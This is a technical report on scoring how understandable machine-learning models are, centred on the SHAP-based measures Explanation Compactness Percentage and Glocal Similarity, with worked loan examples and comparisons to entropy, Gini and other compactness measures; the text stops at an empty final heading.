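# Explanation compactness and agreement with global explanations as measures of how understandable a model is

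## What does it mean to explain a model's predictions, and why score the explanations?

Explanation compactness and agreement with global explanations are two properties that researchers use to score how understandable a machine-learning model is. Compactness measures how few of the model's inputs a person has to consider to follow one of its predictions. Agreement measures whether the reasons for that prediction match the reasons for the model's predictions in general. A computer can calculate both from the model and a dataset, without human participants. The scores are part of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the branch of machine learning that tries to make complex models understandable to people.

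The models discussed here learn from examples. A bank might have a table of past applicants, with a row for each person and a column for each feature, such as income, age or missed payments, along with a record of who repaid. A training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs fit the known outcomes, and the bank can then use it to predict whether a new applicant will repay. Some models are easy to follow. A short decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, and the path through them explains the prediction. A neural network or a random forest (a large collection of decision trees that vote) uses thousands of numbers that a reader can't interpret. Researchers call such a model a black box, and the bank may be able to inspect every number in it and still not know why an applicant got a loan.

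A common way to explain a black box is a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. The number is positive if the feature raised the prediction, negative if it lowered it, and near zero if it hardly mattered. This is a local explanation because it covers a single prediction, whereas a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggest that different people need the two kinds. Someone who wants a justification for one loan decision needs a local explanation, while someone checking the bank's model for bias needs to know what it relies on in general.

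### How SHAP divides up a prediction

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the attribution method that matters most here. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's prediction for this applicant and its average prediction.

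We can find out what a feature contributes by taking it away and seeing what changes. Since a trained model needs a value in every column, SHAP fills in the missing values from background data, a set of reference rows. To get the model's output when only the applicant's income is known, we keep the income, copy everything else from a background row, and run the model. We repeat this for every other background row and average the outputs. If we keep none of the applicant's features, the result is the model's average output on the background data, which is the base value.

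There is a second difficulty: how much a feature adds can depend on which features are already in place. SHAP therefore averages over all the possibilities. Imagine adding the applicant's features one at a time, in some order, and noting how far the output moves when feature $j$ goes in. The attribution $\phi_j$ is the average of that movement over every possible order. Written in terms of subsets, it is

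$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\bigl[f_{S \cup \{j\}}(x) - f_S(x)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the set of all $m$ features, $S$ is a subset that leaves out $j$, and $f_S(x)$ is the averaged output when only the features in $S$ keep the applicant's values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$. Every order starts at the base value and ends at the actual prediction, so the attributions always add up:

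$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \dots + \phi_m$$

with $\phi_0$ as the base value.

With two features, the whole calculation can be done by hand. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, use a model that recommends whom a moving company should hire, and their numbers also work for a loan. The loan model outputs 1 (grant) if the applicant has both a sufficient income and a clean repayment record, and 0 (refuse) otherwise. The background data are ten past applicants, of whom five had both, four had only the income, and one had neither. A new applicant has both, and we want to explain why the model outputs 1.

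- With neither feature known, the output is the average over the ten rows, 0.5. This is the base value.
- With only the income known, the record comes from the background rows, half of which are clean, so the average output is 0.5.
- With only the record known, the income comes from the background rows, nine in ten of which are sufficient, so the average output is 0.9.
- With both known, the output is 1.

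If income goes in first, it adds nothing (the value stays at 0.5), and the record then adds 0.5. If the record goes in first, it adds 0.4, and income then adds 0.1. Averaging over the two orders gives (0 + 0.1)/2 = 0.05 for income and (0.5 + 0.4)/2 = 0.45 for the record. Adding these to the starting value gives 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.45 = 1, the same total that both orders reach.

The record gets nine times as much credit as income, even though the model treats the two conditions identically and rejects anyone who fails either one. This happens because an attribution is always a comparison with the background data, where nearly everyone has a sufficient income, so having one barely sets this applicant apart. If all four combinations of income and record were equally common in that data, each feature would get 0.375.

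The same thing happens with real credit data. Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021), in *Do not explain without context*, trained a model on ten financial variables to predict who would fall behind on a loan, then explained its prediction for one applicant by comparing that applicant with three different groups. Monthly income mattered most when the group was all applicants or those who had repaid. When the group was those who had defaulted, the number of seriously late payments and the share of available credit in use mattered more than income, and the contribution of the share of credit in use also changed sign. Any score computed from SHAP values therefore depends on the comparison group too.

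The explanation also depends on how one draws the missing values. Lundberg and Lee's definition takes them from rows that resemble the applicant on the known features. Merrick and Taly show that this can credit a feature the model never uses. Suppose a model uses only income. In the ten rows above, everybody with a clean record also has a sufficient income, so learning that the record is clean raises the expected output, and the record receives 0.05, the same as income. Kernel SHAP, the version that works with any model, in practice draws the missing values without regard to the known ones, so it gives the unused feature zero.

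*Streamlining models with explanations in the learning loop*, by Lomuscio, Bajardi and colleagues (2023), proposed the two scores this report covers, which are based on Kernel SHAP. They could not use the formula above directly, because the number of subsets doubles with each feature and their widest dataset had 43 columns, giving nearly nine trillion subsets. Kernel SHAP instead estimates the values with a weighted linear regression. Each extra background row still adds computation, and Lomuscio and colleagues limited themselves to four.

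### From one applicant to the whole dataset

The usual way to turn SHAP's local explanations into a global one is to compute them for every row and average the absolute values. Here are the attributions for all ten past applicants in the loan example, computed using the same ten rows as background data.

| Applicant has | Number of applicants | Prediction | Income | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
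| Income and clean record | 5 | 1 | +0.05 | +0.45 |
| Income only | 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Neither | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Mean absolute attribution | 10 | | 0.05 | 0.45 |

We have to drop the signs before averaging, because otherwise the positive and negative numbers would cancel and both features would average exactly zero. As a result, the global list shows how much a feature tends to matter, but not whether it helps or hurts.

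A global explanation also hides differences between cases. Globally the record matters nine times as much as income, but for the applicant with neither, the two matter equally. For the four with only income, income does not matter at all. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that a feature that is important globally may be unimportant in a particular case, and vice versa.

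One reason to use local explanations, even though a single global one would save reading, is that a global explanation can need to be far more complex. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) defines an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the model, and analyzes how complex that function must be to stay within a given error. For a global explanation, the necessary complexity can grow exponentially with the number of features. For a local one, with the number of features fixed, it grows only with the logarithm of how steeply the model's output can change relative to the error allowed. These are measures of mathematical complexity, not of how much a person has to read, but they suggest why a short account of one decision may exist where a short account of the whole model does not.

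### Faithful is one thing, understandable another

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, a method that explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the black box's outputs on similar inputs. They wanted explanations to be understandable to people and faithful, meaning that they match the black box's behaviour on inputs close to the one being explained. LIME looks for the explanation with the lowest sum of two penalties, one for unfaithfulness and one for complexity, which implies that the two aims can conflict.

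In the loan example, "Refused because of the repayment record" is a short explanation, and it is faithful for the four applicants who had the income. For the applicant who had neither the income nor a good repayment record, it is just as short and easy to understand, but it leaves out half of the reason.

An explanation can be faithful without looking sensible. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation of one of its predictions picked out words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These have nothing to do with religion, but "Posting" happened to appear almost exclusively in the atheism examples. The explanation looked absurd because it had usefully revealed that the classifier was relying on absurd evidence. A person who finds an explanation strange cannot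 tell from the explanation alone whether the model or the explanation method is at fault. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) therefore separate correctness (their word for faithfulness) from plausibility in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*.

### Why leave people out of the evaluation?

An obvious way to test whether people understand an explanation is to ask them. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe two ways to do this. Experts can use the explanations on the real task, as when doctors make diagnoses, or lay people can attempt a simplified version. In their third option, which involves no people, the researcher picks a formal quantity that is easy to measure, such as the number of features in the explanation, and uses it as a proxy for understanding.

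Proxies are attractive partly because experiments with people take time and money and need approval from ethics boards. Some experiments would be unethical, and a half-finished method may not justify one yet. Nauta and colleagues collect further arguments from the literature. Small changes to a method's settings can produce thousands of different explanations, far more than any study with people could test. People may also prefer simple explanations that fit their expectations over ones that reflect the model better. This last argument supports proxies for faithfulness, but it is harder to use in support of compactness, which also rewards simplicity. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proposes a more modest role for proxies, in which researchers compute them first to decide which methods merit an expensive study.

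Doshi-Velez and Kim, though, considered proxies most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the kind of model, or the quantity being measured, goes with understanding. Researchers have often skipped that step. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve leading conferences between 2014 and 2020, and found that 22% included a study with users, while 33% offered only illustrative examples. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found such validation in 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. They counted every paper with the relevant keywords, including many that may never have proposed a method, so the two percentages don't contradict each other.

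### Where compactness and agreement come in

Compactness is an established proxy. Nauta and colleagues included it among twelve properties of a good explanation, with the motto "less is more". *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a larger and more recent review, sorts the measures from 362 publications into 41 groups and relates them to seven criteria, including compactness, which it calls parsimony. The group of measures based on an explanation's size draws on 51 publications, the third-highest count of the 41.

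Dembinsky and colleagues rank these properties by importance rather than popularity. They put faithfulness first, because without it an explanation can be arbitrary. Stability comes second and parsimony third, because a short explanation is not necessarily reliable. Their example is an explanation that names the same concept for every input, which would be very short and perfectly stable but almost certainly wrong.

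Agreement with a global explanation is not one of the seven criteria. Two of them sound close to it, but one requires that nearly identical inputs get similar explanations, and the other that the same input get the same explanation each time. Neither requires explanations for different applicants to be similar. If anything, the reviews support the opposite. Dembinsky and colleagues consider it natural for people to expect different inputs to have different explanations, and Nauta and colleagues record a similar demand for cases from different populations.

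The argument for compactness is that people can hold only a few items in mind. Ribeiro and colleagues argued that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to a prediction, no user can reasonably be expected to comprehend it, even if they can see every weight. Dembinsky and colleagues also appeal to limited mental capacity. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) raises the same limits as an objection to explanations that list enough feature values to guarantee a prediction, because such lists are often too long to use. Lomuscio and colleagues speak of keeping the information "cognitively manageable", and they cite a study of recommender systems in which users lost interest after 4.32 features on average. Subhash and colleagues define compactness as the mental effort an explanation demands, but point out that the formulas they found in the literature measure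 some form of size instead.

Lomuscio and colleagues argue for agreement on the grounds that "a user will be confused by the system if explanations vary significantly". Someone who has learned from the global explanation which features usually drive the model must make an extra effort when a local explanation highlights different ones. If every prediction had the same explanation, they argue, one simple and transparent rule could replace the black box. For the claim about confusion, they cite a 2003 article on invariance and causality by the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, not an experiment on users. The case for agreement therefore starts out weaker than the case for compactness, whatever later studies of people may show. Lomuscio and colleagues nevertheless gave each property its own score. Explanation Compactness Percentage (XCP) is the share of features whose attributions are negligible,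 and Glocal Similarity (Sim) is the share of features on which a local explanation and the global one agree about relevance.

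## How are explanation compactness and agreement with a global explanation calculated?

Lomuscio and colleagues calculate both scores from a table of absolute SHAP attributions, with a row for each row of the dataset (each applicant, in the loan example) and a column for each of the $m$ features. They count a feature as relevant to a prediction if its absolute attribution is above a threshold, $\varepsilon$, which they set at 0.01, and as irrelevant if it is below.

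### The two definitions

XCP is the share of features that are irrelevant. If $E_{ij}$ is the attribution of feature $j$ for row $i$, then

$$\mathrm{XCP}(i) = \frac{\#\{\,j : |E_{ij}| < \varepsilon\,\}}{m}$$

so a prediction that depends on 4 features out of 20 has an XCP of 80%. Lomuscio and colleagues define the score in words and do not spell out how to combine the rows. The natural reading is to average over them. Since every row has the same number of features, the average is also the share of all the entries in the table that fall below the threshold.

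Sim takes three steps. The first is to build the global explanation by averaging each column of the table over all $n$ rows:

$$g_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |E_{ij}|$$

The second is to turn this global vector, and each row of the table, into a string of zeros and ones, with a 1 wherever the value is greater than the threshold. The third is to count the positions at which a row's string differs from the global string (the Hamming distance between them), divide by the number of features, and subtract the result from one:

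$$\mathrm{Sim}(i) = 1 - \frac{c(\bar{E}_i, \bar{g})}{m}$$

Here $\bar{E}_i$ and $\bar{g}$ are the two strings and $c$ is the number of differences between them. Each row has its own Sim value, and Lomuscio and colleagues plot the distribution of these values for each model.

"Glocal" is a blend of global and local, and researchers use it in several ways. *Glocal Explanations of Expected Goal Models in Soccer* (2023) traces the word to GlocalX, a method by Setzu and colleagues that merges similar local explanations into a global one. The soccer paper uses it for explanations of a group of rows, such as all the shots by one team. Glocal Similarity is a number that compares a local explanation with the global one, not an explanation in either of these senses.

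### A worked example

Suppose the bank's model uses five features and the dataset has only three applicants, A, B and C. The first five columns of numbers are absolute attributions.

| | Income | Record | Debt | Age | Years at address | As zeros and ones | XCP | Sim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 1 1 0 0 0 | 60% | 0.8 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.005 | 0.08 | 0.003 | 0 | 1 0 1 0 0 | 60% | 0.8 |
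| C | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 1 1 0 0 0 | 60% | 0.8 |
| Global | 0.20 | 0.075 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 1 1 1 0 0 | | |

Three of each applicant's five attributions are below 0.01, so XCP is 60% for every row and for the model as a whole. To calculate Sim, we compare each applicant's string with the global one. A and C differ from it only on debt, which is on the global list but irrelevant to them. B differs only on the repayment record. Each string differs from the global one in one of five positions, so Sim is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8 for all three applicants.

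No applicant's set of relevant features matches the global set, even though Sim is a fairly high 0.8. The global set has three features, and each applicant's has two. Debt is in the global set only because of B, whose value of 0.08 raises the average over the three applicants to 0.03.

### What the averaging does

The global vector averages the sizes of attributions across applicants, so a feature can get onto the global list by having large attributions for a few people. For example, a feature with an attribution of 0.08 for some applicants and zero for the rest is globally relevant if it matters to more than one applicant in eight. A feature can also be relevant to most people but missing from the global list. An attribution of 0.011 for 80% of applicants and zero for the others averages 0.0088, which is too low to be included.

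The global list could instead contain every feature that is relevant to more than half of the applicants. In the example, these are income and the repayment record. A and C would then have a Sim of 1 and B would have 0.6, which shows that B is the unusual one, whereas the average gives all three the same score.

Averaging also makes each person's Sim depend on who else is in the dataset. If we drop B, the average for debt falls to 0.005, the global list shrinks to income and the repayment record, and Sim for A and C rises from 0.8 to 1, even though neither the model nor their own explanations have changed. In the original experiments, Lomuscio and colleagues rebalanced their datasets before training so that neither outcome was much more common than the other. Their global vectors therefore describe that artificial mix of cases.

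*Summarize with Caution* (2022) compares this usual average with alternatives that add other summary statistics to the mean. The paper warns against relying too much on averages, particularly when people use explanations to check whether a model is fair.

### What the threshold does

The threshold is a fixed amount of model output, not a share of the largest attribution or of the total. Lomuscio and colleagues used neural networks that output a number between 0 and 1, which one can read as a probability, so a feature is relevant if it moves the prediction by more than one percentage point. A threshold of 0.01 would make little sense for a model that predicts house prices in euros, because almost any feature the model uses would move the output by more than a cent.

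The choice of threshold affects both scores. Here are the results for the same three applicants at four thresholds.

| Threshold | Features on the global list | XCP (average) | Sim for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0035 | Income, record, debt | 40% | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.01 | Income, record, debt | 60% | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |
| 0.05 | Income, record | 60% | 1, 0.6, 1 |
| 0.11 | Income | 73% | 1, 1, 0.8 |

Raising the threshold never lowers XCP, because an attribution that was already too small to count stays too small. Sim can rise or fall, because a higher threshold removes features from both the global list and the individual ones. In this example, average agreement is perfect at the lowest threshold and worst at 0.01.

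Lomuscio and colleagues say that the threshold "requires some tuning". They found 0.01 a good indicator of low attributions on their four datasets, which had between 15 and 43 columns, but thought that datasets with hundreds of features might need a smaller value. They were discussing one of their retraining methods, which uses the same threshold to decide what is irrelevant, but the same reasoning applies to the scores. SHAP divides a fixed total, the gap between the prediction and the base value, among all the features. Suppose the gap is 0.5 and the features share it equally. With 20 features, each gets 0.025 and all are relevant. With 100 features, each gets 0.005, so none is relevant and XCP is 100%, which makes an explanation with no relevant features look perfectly compact.

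They do not explain how to tune the threshold. There is no obvious target, since nobody has a record of which features a person would consider relevant. Two researchers could therefore choose different thresholds in good faith and get scores that are not comparable.

### What the zeros and ones leave out

Converting the attributions to zeros and ones removes their sign, size and order. This can matter a lot, as the previous section's example of ten past applicants and only two features shows. The global attributions there were 0.05 for income and 0.45 for the repayment record, so both features are globally relevant.

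The five applicants with both a sufficient income and a clean record got +0.05 for income and +0.45 for the record. These values match the global ones exactly in size, and Sim is 1. The applicant with neither got −0.25 for each feature. These values differ from the global ones in both sign and proportion, but Sim is still 1 because both features are above the threshold. Only the four applicants with the income but not the record get a lower Sim, 0.5, because income contributed nothing to their predictions.

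Losing the sign is partly unavoidable because this global vector has no signs to compare. The vector does contain size and order, but Lomuscio and colleagues choose not to use them, saying they want to compare explanations "in terms of their respective sets of explaining features". A user who only wants to know which features to look at would lose little by this. But Sim does not measure whether the global explanation correctly identifies the feature that mattered most.

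### Agreement about what does not matter

Sim gives equal weight to features that are relevant in both explanations and features that are irrelevant in both. In the five-feature example, A agrees with the global explanation on four features. Income and the repayment record are relevant in both, while age and years at address are irrelevant in both. If the bank deleted age and years at address and the remaining attributions stayed the same, A's Sim would fall from 0.8 to 0.67.

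Counting the features that both explanations leave out has some merit. If a loan officer has learned from the global explanation to ignore age, and age is indeed irrelevant to the current applicant, the global explanation has helped. But in a wide dataset most features are irrelevant to most predictions, so these shared absences can dominate the score. The widest dataset that Lomuscio and colleagues used has 43 columns. If the global explanation had six relevant features and one student's explanation had four completely different ones, the two strings would differ in ten places. Sim would then be 33/43, or 0.77, even though the explanations have no relevant feature in common. On their narrowest dataset, with 15 columns, the same mismatch would give 5/15, or 0.33.

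XCP depends on the width of the dataset in a similar way because it is a share rather than a count. Nauta and colleagues call the relative measure sparsity and the absolute one size. Four relevant features give an XCP of 73% in the 15-column dataset and 91% in the 43-column one, although the reader has the same four features to think about. A single fact about a student, such as a parent's job, can also take up several columns, because Lomuscio and colleagues split each categorical feature with several possible values into one column per value. This turned the 30 original features of their student dataset into 43 columns.

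### The reasons for the scores

The purpose of the scores helps explain many of these choices. Lomuscio and colleagues wanted to use explanations during training so that the resulting model would better fit how people understand explanations. They had in mind a user who receives an explanation and decides based only on the most relevant features. They worried that this could mislead the user, since the model might produce a different output if given only those features. They therefore retrained the model on data that kept mainly the locally relevant features, and needed a way to check whether the retrained model relied on fewer features.

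XCP served as that check. It compares two models on the same dataset, with the same columns and threshold, so it does little harm that the score is a share and not a count. The problems with width arise when someone compares XCP across datasets or judges whether a particular value is good. Lomuscio and colleagues also make the broader claim that sparser explanations are "naturally more interpretable for human users". They offer no experiment to support it and leave a study with real decision makers for future work.

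Besides the worry about confusing the user, they argue for Sim by considering the limiting case in which all the local explanations are the same. One transparent rule could then, they argue, replace the black box with no loss of accuracy, and this would be the simplest case for the user because each feature would have the same impact on every prediction. They accept that such a replacement is not always possible, and present Sim as a measure of how close the local explanations are to a common one.

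Taken literally, the limiting case does not work for SHAP. The attributions and the base value add up to the prediction, so two applicants with identical attributions, signs included, must have identical predictions. A model with the same SHAP explanation for everyone would make the same prediction for everyone. It could be replaced with something simpler, but it would be useless for deciding who gets a loan. The argument makes more sense for explanations that give each feature a weight to multiply its value by, as in the linear models that LIME fits. If those weights and the constant term were the same for every applicant, they would amount to a single linear formula. Lomuscio and colleagues group LIME and SHAP as "local linear explanations", which may be why they do not separate the two cases.

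Explanations can also be very different and still have a perfect Sim. At a threshold of 0.0035, A, B and C all have a Sim of 1, although debt is B's second most important feature and hardly matters for A. A perfect score guarantees only that the same features are above the threshold for everyone. The model could still combine those features in a complicated way, and that way could differ between applicants.

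Lomuscio and colleagues warn that a high Sim does not make one model better than another, only more consistent in which features it treats as relevant, and they mention that a linear model would score perfectly. Later, though, they describe greater similarity to a global explanation as a desirable property of streamlining, and count it as a shortcoming when one of their methods fails to deliver it consistently. The two positions are compatible if consistency is one of several good qualities to weigh against each other, including accuracy, but the paper does not indicate how much weight to give it. The paper gives no warning about XCP similar to the one about Sim.

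### Have other researchers used the scores?

Lomuscio and colleagues first presented the scores at an IEEE data science conference in 2022, and the 2023 version of the paper has the same definitions. Their code and data are public. No later paper appears to use either score by name.

Two publications that might be expected to mention these scores do not cite the paper by Lomuscio and colleagues. One is a review by Dembinsky and colleagues, which does cover the components of both scores. It lists five papers, published between 2019 and 2022, that count the features above a relevance threshold. One of these, from 2019, also divides by the size of the input. XCP is nearly the same measure, except that it counts the irrelevant features instead of the relevant ones. The review also describes converting two attributions to zeros and ones and calculating the accuracy of one against the other, which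 is the same arithmetic as Sim. So the calculations were mostly not new in 2022. Lomuscio and colleagues added the comparison of each local explanation with the dataset's average, and treated the result as a property of the model.

The other publication is *Axiomatic Explainer Globalness via Optimal Transport* (Hill, Bone and colleagues, 2024). Hill and colleagues measure how similar a method's explanations are across a dataset, and write that there had been "no previous attempts at quantification". Sim, from two years earlier, is arguably such an attempt, and Hill and colleagues use the same Hamming distance for explanations that only list the relevant features. But they want to choose between explanation methods for a given model, whereas Lomuscio and colleagues keep the method fixed and compare models.

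Other researchers may have missed the scores rather than rejected them, since the definitions take up only a few paragraphs in a paper that is mainly about retraining. The lack of uptake leaves anyone who calculates an XCP or a Sim today with little to compare it to. Lomuscio and colleagues tried several kinds of model but reported results for only one, a neural network with a single hidden layer, on four datasets.

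## How else can the size of an explanation be measured?

XCP depends on a threshold that nobody knows how to set. Several other measures avoid the problem by working with shares. If we divide each feature's absolute attribution by the sum of them all, the results add up to one, whatever the units of the model's output:

$$p_j = \frac{|\phi_j|}{\sum_{k=1}^{m} |\phi_k|}$$

Suppose the six features in one explanation, the tapering explanation, have shares of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. In another, the even explanation, three features have a third each and the other three have nothing. Reasonable measures differ on which explanation is smaller.

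### Measuring concentration

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define the complexity of an explanation as the entropy of its shares:

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_j \ln p_j$$

Entropy is zero when one feature has all the importance, and it reaches its maximum, $\ln m$, when all $m$ features have equal shares. The tapering explanation has an entropy of 1.31 and the even one has 1.10, so the even one is simpler by this measure. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally important features that would have the same entropy, which is 3.7 for the tapering explanation and exactly 3 for the even one.

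Entropy corrects one of XCP's failures. XCP was a perfect 100% for 100 equal attributions that all fell below the threshold, whereas their entropy is the maximum possible. But entropy uses only each attribution's share of the total, which doesn't reflect how much there was to explain. An applicant whose prediction barely differs from the base value can have the same shares as one whose attributions are a hundred times larger.

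*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) points out that entropies from different datasets are hard to compare because the maximum entropy depends on the number of features. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that interpret documents, therefore uses a normalized entropy. It also groups related features and combines their attributions before measuring anything. This grouping would also help with the split-up categorical features in Lomuscio and colleagues' student data.

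The Gini index, best known as a measure of income inequality, is an alternative to entropy. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, use it to compare the explanations of models trained in different ways. *H-Sets* (2026), a paper about image classifiers, gives the formula, which for shares sorted from smallest, $p_{(1)}$, to largest, $p_{(m)}$, is

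$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{m} p_{(k)}\,\frac{m-k+0.5}{m}$$

The smallest shares get the largest weights in the sum, so moving attribution from a large feature to a small one lowers $G$. The index is 0 when all features have equal shares and $1 - 1/m$ when one feature has all the attribution, which is 0.83 for six features and almost 1 for an image with thousands of pixels. The tapering explanation has a Gini index of 0.53 and the even one has 0.50, so this time the tapering one is simpler.

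The two measures disagree because they weight small attributions differently. The three weakest features of the tapering explanation hold only 10% of the attribution but account for a quarter of its entropy. The Gini index is less sensitive to them, and it also rates the tapering explanation as more compact because one feature stands out from the next two.

A theoretical argument for the Gini index comes from *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008), by Hurley and Rickard, which tests common measures against six properties that a sparsity measure should have. Only the Gini index has all six. One of these properties is that duplicating every entry should leave the score unchanged. Hurley and Rickard concede that this is debatable for some applications, and explanations are surely one of them. Someone reading six reasons instead of three has more to take in, even if the proportions are the same.

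The Gini index also rises when a dataset has more irrelevant columns. Adding six columns that the model ignores would raise the tapering explanation's index from 0.53 to 0.76, without changing what the reader needs to know. The unnormalized entropy would stay at 1.31. Chalasani and colleagues allow for this kind of effect by reporting how much a training method improves the index, as well as its level. Even an ordinary model can get a high score on some of their datasets, because most of a picture of a handwritten digit is black, and a table of mushrooms with 22 categorical features turns into 120 mostly empty columns.

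Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*, measure how far the shares are from being equal. If $P$ is the list of shares, $U$ gives every feature $1/m$, and $M$ is the average of the two, their spread divergence is

$$S_D = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(U\,\|\,M), \qquad D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M) = \sum_j p_j \log_2 \frac{p_j}{m_j}$$

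Here $m_j$ is the $j$-th entry of $M$. A divergence of zero means that all features matter equally, and higher values mean more concentration. The tapering explanation gets 0.18 and the even one 0.31, which agrees with the entropy. Munoz and colleagues describe the range as 0 to 1, but with six features, even an explanation that uses only one of them reaches just 0.65.

Munoz and colleagues apply this measure to a global list of importances, not to single predictions. A poor score can therefore mean that the individual explanations are long, or that they are short but different from each other. Bhatt and colleagues give an example with two explanations of the same prediction, (−1, 0) and (0, 1). Each uses only one of the two features and has zero entropy, but their average, (−0.5, 0.5), uses both equally and has the highest entropy possible. Averaging over applicants can have the same effect.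 If income alone decides half of the cases and the repayment record alone decides the rest, every local explanation is as short as possible, yet the global list is completely even.

### Counting the features that reach a target

It may be more natural to ask how many features we would have to list before we had covered most of the explanation. Munoz and colleagues call their version alpha-feature importance. With the shares sorted from largest to smallest, it is

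$$FI_\alpha = \frac{1}{m}\,\min\Bigl\{k : \sum_{j=1}^{k} p_{(j)} \ge \alpha\Bigr\}$$

For $\alpha = 0.8$, the tapering explanation needs three features (0.50 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.90), so its score is 3/6, or 50%.

*Measuring Model Understandability by means of Shapley Additive Explanations* (Mariotti, Alonso-Moral and Gatt, 2022) proposed a similar measure, SHAP Length. *Navigating the Landscape of Explainable AI* (Mariotti, 2023) defines it using an explanation's mass, its completeness, and the idea of an explanation that is p% complete. In effect, SHAP Length is the number of features, taken largest first, needed to make up p% of the total absolute SHAP value. Mariotti uses 98%, which is demanding, since the tapering explanation needs five of its six features to reach it.

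| Measure | Tapering explanation | Even explanation | Simpler one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.31 | 1.10 | Even |
| Gini index | 0.53 | 0.50 | Tapering |
| Spread divergence | 0.18 | 0.31 | Even |
| Features holding 70% | 2 | 3 | Tapering |
| Features holding 80% | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| Features holding 98% | 5 | 3 | Even |

The last three rows use the same measure with different targets, so the choice of target can decide the result, just as the choice of threshold can. Neither result is wrong, because a loan officer who reads only the top two reasons will learn more from the tapering explanation, while one who needs the complete explanation will finish the even one sooner. Subhash and colleagues remark that entropy is convenient to compute but may not match how people think about complexity, and the same is true of every measure in the table.

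SHAP Length has a practical advantage over older measures of model size because it can be used to compare different types of model. One can count the nodes of a decision tree or the coefficients of a linear model, but there is no obvious way to compare the two counts. SHAP values can be computed for both, and for neural networks. Mariotti plots the average 98% SHAP Length of decision trees against their numbers of nodes and leaves, and describes the relationship as proportional. SHAP Length is therefore consistent with the tree-based counts, but those counts are themselves proxies for how understandable a model is, so this relationship is not evidence that people find models with short explanations easier to follow.

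Mariotti and colleagues also introduced SHAP Interaction Length, which accounts for interactions, cases where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. A plain list of attributions hides these. In the earlier example of a bank that requires both a sufficient income and a clean record, SHAP gave an approved applicant 0.05 for income and 0.45 for the record. Interaction values, an extension of SHAP, divide the same total into 0 for income alone, 0.40 for the record alone and 0.10 for the pair. This shows that all of income's credit comes from its combination with the record.

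### Testing whether the top features are enough

All of these measures can be calculated from the attributions alone. If the attributions are wrong, the explanation can still look pleasingly short. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, propose a count that goes back to the model. To find the effective complexity of an explanation, we hold its top $k$ features at their actual values, let all the others vary, and see how far the prediction strays. The effective complexity is the smallest $k$ for which the expected error is below a chosen tolerance:

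$$k^* = \min\bigl\{k : \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,\ell(y^*, f(x_{\text{top }k}, X_{\text{rest}}))\,\bigr] < \epsilon\bigr\}$$

Here $y^*$ is the original prediction and $\ell$ measures the error. We can't calculate this for the tapering explanation, because we can't work out from its six shares what the model would do if the weaker features changed.

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez first tried the measure on a formula with six inputs, two of which do nothing:

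$$f(x) = \tfrac{2}{3}e^{x_0+x_1} - x_3 \sin(x_2) + x_2$$

They explained its value at a point where $x_3$ is 0.99. Three attribution methods correctly gave nonzero values to exactly four inputs, but for two of them the effective complexity was 3. With $x_3$ fixed at 0.99, the last two terms almost cancel, and moving $x_2$ across its whole range from 0 to 1 changes the output by at most 0.17. The same move in $x_0$ changes it by 1.85, so a reader can safely ignore $x_2$. The third method, integrated gradients, had an effective complexity of 4 for the same function because it poorly ranked the inputs, placing $x_0$ below $x_2$ and $x_3$.

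Their other test used a neural network that sorts news excerpts by topic. For one excerpt about mercenaries on trial, all three methods gave nonzero attributions to 25 words, so counting those words could not distinguish the methods. The methods' effective complexities were 17, 13 and 6. To check these values, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez kept only that many top words for each method and replaced the rest with random ones. The predicted topic stayed the same in 77%, 75% and 76% of cases, so six words (including "coup", "equatorial" and "guinea") did about as well as seventeen. The result is striking, but it comes from a single excerpt.

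The name "effective complexity" now has two meanings. Quantus, a popular toolkit for evaluating explanations, also offers a measure by that name, but according to its description on PyPI, a repository of Python software, this measure counts the attributions whose absolute value exceeds a threshold. It is close to the count behind XCP and does not test the model's predictions. Anyone comparing published values needs to check which definition the researchers used.

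### The smallest set that settles the prediction

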